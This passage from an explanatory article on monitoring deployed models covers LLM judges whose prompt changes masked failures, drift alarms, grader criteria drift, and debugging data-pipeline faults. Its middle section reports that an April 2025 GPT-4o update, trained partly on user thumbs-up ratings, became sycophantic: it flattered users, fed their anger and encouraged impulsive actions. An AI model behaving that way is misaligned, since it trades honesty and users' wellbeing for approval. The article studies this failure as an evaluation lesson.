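| o3 | 0.871 | 0.829 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.856 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 | 0.836 | 0.528 |

With the rewritten prompt, GPT-5's performance fell almost to the level of guessing. Target kept the prompt for o3 because software could read the replies more easily and there were fewer alarms. The share of pairs that o3 flagged fell from 24.1% to 20.3%, which would look like better recommendations on a monitoring chart, although the products were almost exactly the same. With the new prompt, o3 caught only 32% of the bad pairs of substitute products, down from 63%.

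A provider can cause a similar change by replacing the model behind an endpoint. Target's system runs every four hours, compares each run with the past seven days, and warns if the average score drops by 1.5 points or the alarm rate rises by 15 percentage points. It also compares the past week with the past month to find slow declines. The operators chose these limits as a starting point, and a change as small as o3's would not reach them. Nesen and colleagues intend the check to complement a fixed set of cases that the judge regrades periodically. Regrading these cases works like using fixed prompts to detect a changed model.

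Human reviewers are an imperfect standard as well. Target's two reviewers agreed on 85% of the pairs, but they would have agreed on 71% by chance because most pairs were acceptable. They agreed with o3 about as often as with each other. How a team defines failure matters even more. Of 116 alarms that experts reviewed, 56% (65) were correct under the strict definition of a mismatch and 84% (98) under a broader one that counted alarms worth acting on.

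Graders can also change their definition of a good answer without noticing. Shreya Shankar and her colleagues named this effect "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying nine practitioners who graded model outputs. People need criteria to grade answers, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. In March, the shop's staff might accept a correct answer that has no link to the returns policy, then reject the same answer in June after reading complaints from customers who wanted the link.

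To measure how much grading standards have changed, the team can mix 100 old answers into the new batch without identifying them as old. If staff accepted 90 of them in March and accept 84 now, stricter standards explain about six points of any fall in the score. Changing the criteria may well be right, but the team then has to regrade the old answers under the new criteria before comparing the two months.

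### What users' reactions can and cannot show

User ratings need no grader. An A/B test has an advantage over comparing different months because both versions receive requests at the same time, and a holiday or a new mix of customers affects them equally. Detecting a small difference still takes a lot of data, with about 6,500 ratings of each version needed to reliably distinguish 80% approval from 78%.

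Approval is also different from quality, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI described its decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had looked good in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the users' reactions despite the testers' doubts. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and began restoring the old version the next day.

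OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes, which each seemed beneficial, had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company also used such ratings, among other measures, in its A/B tests. A test cannot expose a flaw in a signal that was also used for training, because a model trained to get high ratings will get them in the test too. Adding more users to the A/B test would have made the result more precise but still misleading.

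The expert testers' comments were the better evidence, although they were few and came with no score. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases on the basis of such comments, even when A/B tests look good. Ratings are still useful for finding problems, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. They are weaker evidence that an answer was right, because a customer who is confidently told the wrong returns policy has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the return.

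### From the alarm to the cause

The order in which a team investigates an alarm matters because a data-preparation fault can look exactly like a change in user behavior. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* demonstrates this with a music service's model that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less or because a failed join between two tables replaces their activity with zeros. Only a real drop in listening means that subscribers are more likely to leave.

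The researchers simulated both causes and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. One method reweighted old labelled cases, which assumes that the users changed. The other matched live records to old ones and borrowed their labels, which assumes that only the recording changed. These are the average errors:

| Cause | Assume no change | Reweight old cases | Borrow old labels |
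|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

When the join failed, reweighting gave a less accurate estimate than making no adjustment. The paper's own method reproduces each known fault in the old labelled data, then reweights the result using only fields the fault did not affect. In tests with missing values, its estimate of the model's accuracy was off by 3.0 points on average, compared with 4.9 for reweighting alone. The researchers specified which faults were present, so a team has to identify them before using the method.

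The shop's team can therefore work in this order:

1. **Preparation.** The team compares complete live requests with what its test code would have produced, which requires no right answers. It finds that the order service timed out for 11% of delivery questions and that the assistant then told customers they had no orders. This explains the three points lost on delivery.
2. **Mix.** With preparation ruled out for the other types, the team reweights its test results by the live shares. This explains 5.5 points and shows that legal questions need attention first.
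3. **Changed right answers.** The team needs fresh grades here, so it concentrates on types whose accuracy fell without a fault in preparation. In returns, it finds that the assistant still quotes a 30-day period after the shop has cut it to 14. This explains the last 1.5 points. If the right answers had stayed the same, the team would have looked for harder questions within the type.
4. **Changed grader.** Staff regrade a hidden sample of old answers, and the judge regrades its fixed set. If either result has moved, the team corrects the live score and recalculates the earlier steps. When the alarm came from a judge's score alone, this check is cheap enough to do first.

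As with mismatched features, the size of a fault is a poor guide to how urgently it needs repair. In the music service's simulated history, a join failed for many users in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little, while a wrong mapping of payment methods did more damage. To set priorities, the researchers run the model on old labelled data with all the current faults, then again with one repaired, and compare the scores.

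Teams need to check such estimates when the real outcomes arrive, which took 37 days in this case. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply as the cancellation rate nearly doubled, but the estimate did not show the drop. A team that stores each week's estimate can later compare it with the outcome and learn how far to trust the next estimate.
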